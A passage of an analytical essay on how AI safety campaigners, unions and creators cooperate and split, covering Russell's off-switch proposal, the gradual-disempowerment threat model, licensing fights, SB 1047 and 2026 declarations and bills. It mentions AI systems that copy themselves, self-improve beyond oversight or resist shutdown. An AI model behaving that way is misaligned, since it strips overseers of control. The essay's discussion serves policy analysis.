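Russell, who has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, also proposes keeping AI under human control by building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

In an invented example, a machine thinks its plan is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected result is −5. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets a person decide, and the person knows which outcome would occur, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, and the expected result is +5. More generally, if U is the plan's unknown value to the person, the expected result of letting a well-informed person decide is the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the machine can expect from acting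 or switching itself off without asking. The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes.

This design does not protect jobs, and it might make replacing workers easier. One reason to keep an accountant is that an unsupervised AI system might do something disastrous with the accounts. A machine that reliably asks before taking a risk removes that reason. This is an inference from Russell's proposal, not a claim he makes, but it matters for an alliance between the agendas because complete success for safety researchers could speed up the job losses that unions are trying to prevent.

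The proposal also leaves open whose preferences count. Russell's list of unsolved problems includes how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Employment law and collective bargaining already deal with conflicts between owners and workers, and it is hard to see how a machine's designers could settle those conflicts by technical means.

Russell sees a further danger that remains even if people solve the control problem. People may stop passing on knowledge once machines know everything they need to know. Russell told Pomeroy that keeping human knowledge alive has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, in an unbroken chain. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people let a machine run their civilization and forget how it works. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early stage of the same process, in which firms and individuals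 stop investing in skills because they expect AI to take over the work.

The loss of entry-level jobs could become a control problem as well as a labor problem. People can oversee a machine only if some of them understand its work, and they generally learn that work by doing the simpler parts first. If companies stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be fewer experienced people who can notice when an AI system has gone wrong. The studies of young workers did not test this, so it remains a conjecture, but if it is true, safety researchers have their own reason to care about entry-level jobs.

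### Work as a source of political power

The most ambitious version of the argument is that people who lose their economic importance will lose their political influence too. Kulveit's team calls this gradual disempowerment. On their account, governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that governments and economies have always needed human labor, so whoever ran them had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, and consumers, who get most of their money from wages, account for about 70 percent of spending.

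The process could run like this:

1. Companies replace staff with AI because competitors who do so will undercut them. Unions lose leverage, since an employer can use AI in place of strikers.
2. As wages fall, people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and companies have less reason to make what people need.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less to gain from educating citizens or listening to them. Automated police and armies also remove the soldier or officer who might refuse an order.
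4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

At the end of this process, people might be comfortable but unable to change anything, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, still credits them with bringing economic, cultural and political risks into one framework.

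The closest real example is the rentier state, where the government lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to the public, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison supports the idea that governments respond less to people they depend on less, but it does not show that this is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Institutions that people build while governments still need their labor may survive after that need has gone.

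The argument also creates a problem for Russell's remedy. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people who lose their jobs won't go hungry, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit's team still recommends taxing AI revenue progressively, partly to subsidize human participation in key sectors, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to be stopgaps, since companies and countries that evade them will gain an advantage, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control.

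The main objection is that some people will still own the machines. The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough, grants that people will stop earning wages but argues that all income will then go to the owners of capital, who are human, unless AI systems earn and keep money. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied machines may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans, and guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely.

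Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit's team cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this is a case of one human elite replacing another, so it doesn't show that machines can replace both. If AI systems do what their owners want, the objection is the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether everyone would lose power.

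It offers workers little reassurance, because only a small fraction of people will own significant capital, according to the post itself. Someone who lives on wages would lose their income and influence in either case. The two agendas differ on how to classify the result. A safety researcher who fears only that humans will lose control to machines might not count rule by a few owners as an existential risk, but a union would have no reason to consider it less serious than losing control to machines.

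The post's author also thinks people can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual process gives them time to understand it. Waiting is risky if Kulveit's team is even partly right about the mechanism. Strikes work because employers need workers, so each year of automation would leave people with less leverage to respond.

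## Where creators, unions and safety groups have joined forces, and where they have split

Creators have some leverage even without striking, because developers need their work to train the models that then compete with them. In October 2024 the British composer Ed Newton-Rex tried to organize creators to use that leverage with the Statement on AI Training. The one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and demands that it stop.

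Newton-Rex had worked in the AI industry himself, co-founding Jukedeck, an early AI music company, and later leading Stability AI's audio division. According to The Art Newspaper, he resigned in 2023 because Stability AI used copyrighted work without permission and defended this as "fair use", an exception in American copyright law.

The statement opened with 10,000 signatures and soon passed 25,000, as Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry "Unlicensed Use of Creative Works" to Train AI* reported. By 2025 it had nearly 50,000. Some of the signers are businesses that own rights in other people's work. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Sign Petition Condemning Theft by AI Companies* (2024) lists the Association of American Publishers among them, and Penguin Random House's *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024) announced that the company had signed. A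 publisher and a novelist both want developers to pay, but how they divide the money depends on their contract. A publisher that signed the statement could also still buy AI-generated cover art.

### What a license would and would not change

Newton-Rex argues that AI companies pay for two of their three main resources, spending up to $1 million per engineer and $1 billion on computing power for a model, and expect to get the third, training data, for free. He also rejects schemes that let developers use any work unless its creator opts out. He has run such schemes himself and says most people who could opt out never hear about them.

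At a 2025 forum in Washington covered by Publishers Weekly, Newton-Rex gave some evidence of harm. The artist Kelly McKernan's income reportedly fell by 33 percent after the image generator Midjourney used McKernan's work as training data. On the freelance platform Upwork, job postings for writing fell by 8 percent after the release of ChatGPT. These figures suggest that generative AI takes work from creators, but they do not show that training without a license is the cause, since a model trained entirely on licensed illustrations would also compete with McKernan.

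Whether a license makes up for the lost work depends on the fee. Suppose an illustrator earning $40,000 a year loses a third of that income, about $13,000. A single payment of $3,000 would cover less than three months of the loss. The illustrator could refuse to license anything, but one refusal hardly matters to a developer who can get similar pictures from thousands of other people. Creators would need to negotiate together to get a better price, which again raises the problem of freelancers' bargaining rights.

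Licensing would do even less to prevent loss of control. Newton-Rex told the forum that developers who paid for their data would get models "just as capable, just as powerful". He meant to reassure the industry, but if he is right, a licensed model would be no easier to control than an unlicensed one. He also pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from protein structures and not from music or prose. So copyright law would barely affect some of the scientific models that could matter most for biological risks.

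American courts have so far given creators less than the statement demands. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before legal fees. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but thought that other authors might win if they could show that AI-generated books were flooding the market for theirs. That theory is closer to creators' fears because it concerns competition from the model.

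Creators have also sought laws on transparency. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, sponsored a California bill, AB 412, that would require developers to tell copyright owners on request about the use of their work. Such disclosure could also help safety researchers a little, because an evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can check whether the data included the test questions.

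### Actors and a bill about catastrophe

A few weeks before Newton-Rex published the statement, SAG-AFTRA backed California's SB 1047, a bill about AI safety rather than copyright. It would have required the biggest AI companies to test their most powerful models and reduce the risk that someone could use them to attack critical infrastructure or build weapons of mass destruction. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) adds that the bill would have made developers liable for disasters if they lacked appropriate safeguards, and protected employees who reported problems.

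Other unions that supported the bill included the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, according to its sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024). The sponsors also listed more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, as supporters. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that released an AI-generated song urging a veto, according to Government Technology.

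In a letter on the website of the voice actors' association NAVA (2024), a group of organizations asked Governor Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047 the next day. In this case, the campaign for a bill about catastrophic risk did not stop the creators' bill from becoming law. But the two bills are not quite comparable, because publishing a summary is a much smaller burden than SB 1047's liability for disasters. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

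### Two documents from 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought together a much larger coalition around the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its supporters wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, and more than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it. The organizations include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA, as well as safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Stuart Russell and Newton-Rex signed as individuals.

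That spring, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter about AI and work. Its four organizers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Economic Policy Institute, which published the text in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, were among the original signers. So was Data & Society, whose policy director, Brian Chen, had warned against the banner of "safety". The Future of Life Institute signed after the organizers delivered the letter.

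| Subject | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Letter to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | No mention |
| Human control | Off-switches; no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown | No mention |
| Jobs and income | Broadly shared benefits; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work | A federal baseline of protection with a "core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods" |
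| Surveillance and discrimination at work | No workplace clause, but general rights over personal data | Support for members of Congress who have introduced bills on both |
| Collective bargaining | No clause | No explicit mention, only "strong labor protections" |
| Licensing of creative works | No clause | No mention |
| Liability | Legal liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for executives in the gravest cases | No specific demand |
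| State laws | No clause | Federal law should add to state protections, not replace them |
| Control over the rules | Independent standards, free of undue company influence | Congress and the states, in place of industry self-interest |

Both sets of signers want companies to be bound by rules that the companies did not write. Otherwise, the two documents mostly address different issues. A legislator could vote for everything in the letter without doing anything about a system that resists shutdown. The declaration's promise of shared prosperity is vague enough to mean a wage increase, a tax on AI profits or a government check.

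In a supplementary statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the declaration's "spirit" and added the subjects of the AFL-CIO's eight principles, including collective bargaining and copyright, which the declaration had left out. The institute also refused to treat AI adoption as inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations. So an organization can endorse a ban on superintelligence without believing that superintelligence is near, and the coalition can include some people who regard talk of doom as hype.

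The clauses may be missing because the coalition is so broad. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, signed the declaration alongside evangelical leaders and the businessman Richard Branson. A demand for stronger unions would probably have driven some of them away, while hardly anyone objects to a demand for an off-switch.

Signing also requires little commitment. The Future of Life Institute signed too late to influence the letter, and neither document commits anyone to spend money on the other side's cause. Still, the institute signed a text about workers' rights that never mentions extinction, which is some evidence against the view that safety campaigners want to keep labor concerns off the agenda.

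The public's support for the coalition is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and that the same share wanted to prevent AI monopolies and spread the benefits broadly. But one of the main questions contrasted a future in which humans stay in charge and companies are accountable with one in which AI moves fast and avoids heavy rules. The 80 percent support for the first option partly reflects its attractive wording. The published results also don't cover unions or bargaining.

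### A common interest in state laws

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, gives the two camps a more practical reason to cooperate. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that enables the federal government to sue states over their AI laws and withhold grants from them. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called the order "outrageous and likely illegal" in the union's *AFT's Weingarten on President Trump's Executive Order to Gut AI Regulations*. The letter to Congress also included an objection to the order and a request that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling".

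Unions need state legislatures because they can get results there while Congress does nothing. The AFL-CIO, for example, is lobbying states to restrict the surveillance of workers. Safety campaigners also need the states, since SB 1047 and SB 53 were both state bills. Federal pre-emption could undo both groups' gains, so they can oppose it together without agreeing on which danger is worse.

The alliance would be harder to hold together if Congress offered strict federal testing of advanced models in exchange for cancelling state AI laws. A safety group might reasonably accept that deal, because a dangerous model can cause harm far beyond the state where its developer is based. A union would lose state protections against automated firing and get little in return.

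### Weingarten and the bills in Congress

Weingarten has since adopted much of the safety agenda. On September 15, 2026, she took part in the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and five days later she published a column for the American Federation of Teachers, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

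On December 1, *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards. Weingarten also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI modifies and improves itself beyond human oversight. She connects these demands to her members' interests, complaining that the race to build AI shows too little regard for workers' economic security. In September, her union, the AFT, had asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the AI industry's debts because a crash could damage its members' pensions.

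Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to write a similar pause into law. On September 3, 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

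The bill's definition of superintelligence matters to workers because the ban would cover the AI that Russell expects to replace most of them. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is much closer to Russell's general-purpose AI than to a machine far beyond human ability. The definition's breadth is also a weakness, because opponents can argue that the ban would outlaw models people already use.

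Sanders had combined the two agendas more openly in March, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). This bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met several conditions:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking for threats to working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
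- Policies would have to prevent job displacement and share the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers would have to create union jobs, pay prevailing wages and use registered apprenticeships, without raising consumers' electricity bills.

Under the third condition, construction workers would give up the jobs they have now in exchange for better ones later, but this has not persuaded their unions.

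### Why construction unions want more data centers

*Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electrical workers' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, had already announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April, it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

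Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, explains what these unions have to lose. Construction work pays well by the hour but is often irregular. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower in June than a year earlier, while data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. A local electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of this data center work.

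Most electricians leave when a data center is finished, so these jobs depend on continued building. A pause on more powerful AI could therefore threaten them even without a moratorium. Testing requirements are a smaller threat, which may be why the Iron Workers could support SB 1047. Construction unions and safety campaigners can probably agree on rules for how developers release a model, but not on rules that stop the growth of AI.

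Unions that represent office workers and drivers have different interests. After an electricians' union official defended data centers, Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied that labor should unite against the centers because of the technology they make possible. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. This would protect drivers' jobs, and it would also protect passengers if the operators prevented crashes. Companies such as the self-driving truck developer Aurora reply that trucking is dangerous and that safer machines should replace human drivers.

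The AFL-CIO has to represent all of these workers. In April its president, Liz Shuler, stood with Sanders at a press conference where union leaders attacked what they called "AI oligarchs", as Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported. Sanders was using the event to build support for a moratorium on new data centers, but the AFL-CIO has avoided siding with data center opponents. Weingarten, who also appeared there, later said that the AFT did not support a national moratorium.

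### The teachers' union and its partners

The AFT has its own ties to the industry. In 2025 it launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers. The union gets training for its members and some influence over classroom products, while the companies get access to teachers, who could bring their products to millions of children. Two chapter leaders of the AFT's New York City affiliate soon complained in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025) about how little say ordinary members had in the launch.

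The union has changed its position on AI in schools despite the partnership. Sparks (2026) reports that the AFT wanted a "seat at the table" with AI developers in the summer of 2025 but was calling for limits on students' use of AI by May 2026. In September 2026 the union and Microsoft agreed on rules for schools, which the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'* (2026) describes as legally enforceable. The rules require companies to make independently certified commitments on student data, safety and accountability.

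The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union made this agreement with a company that funds its academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real. Weingarten's call for a pause, which would hit OpenAI and Anthropic directly, is good evidence that the funding has not silenced her on catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence of the union's independence on classroom AI, because the companies hope to find customers in schools and a union that depends on them for training might settle for less.

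Weingarten argues that developers' safety commitments should be binding and independently verified across the industry, as the AFT already requires of companies that want to work in schools. A school district can enforce this requirement by refusing to buy a product. But a company can train a dangerous model without selling anything to a school, so only a government could impose the same requirement on it.
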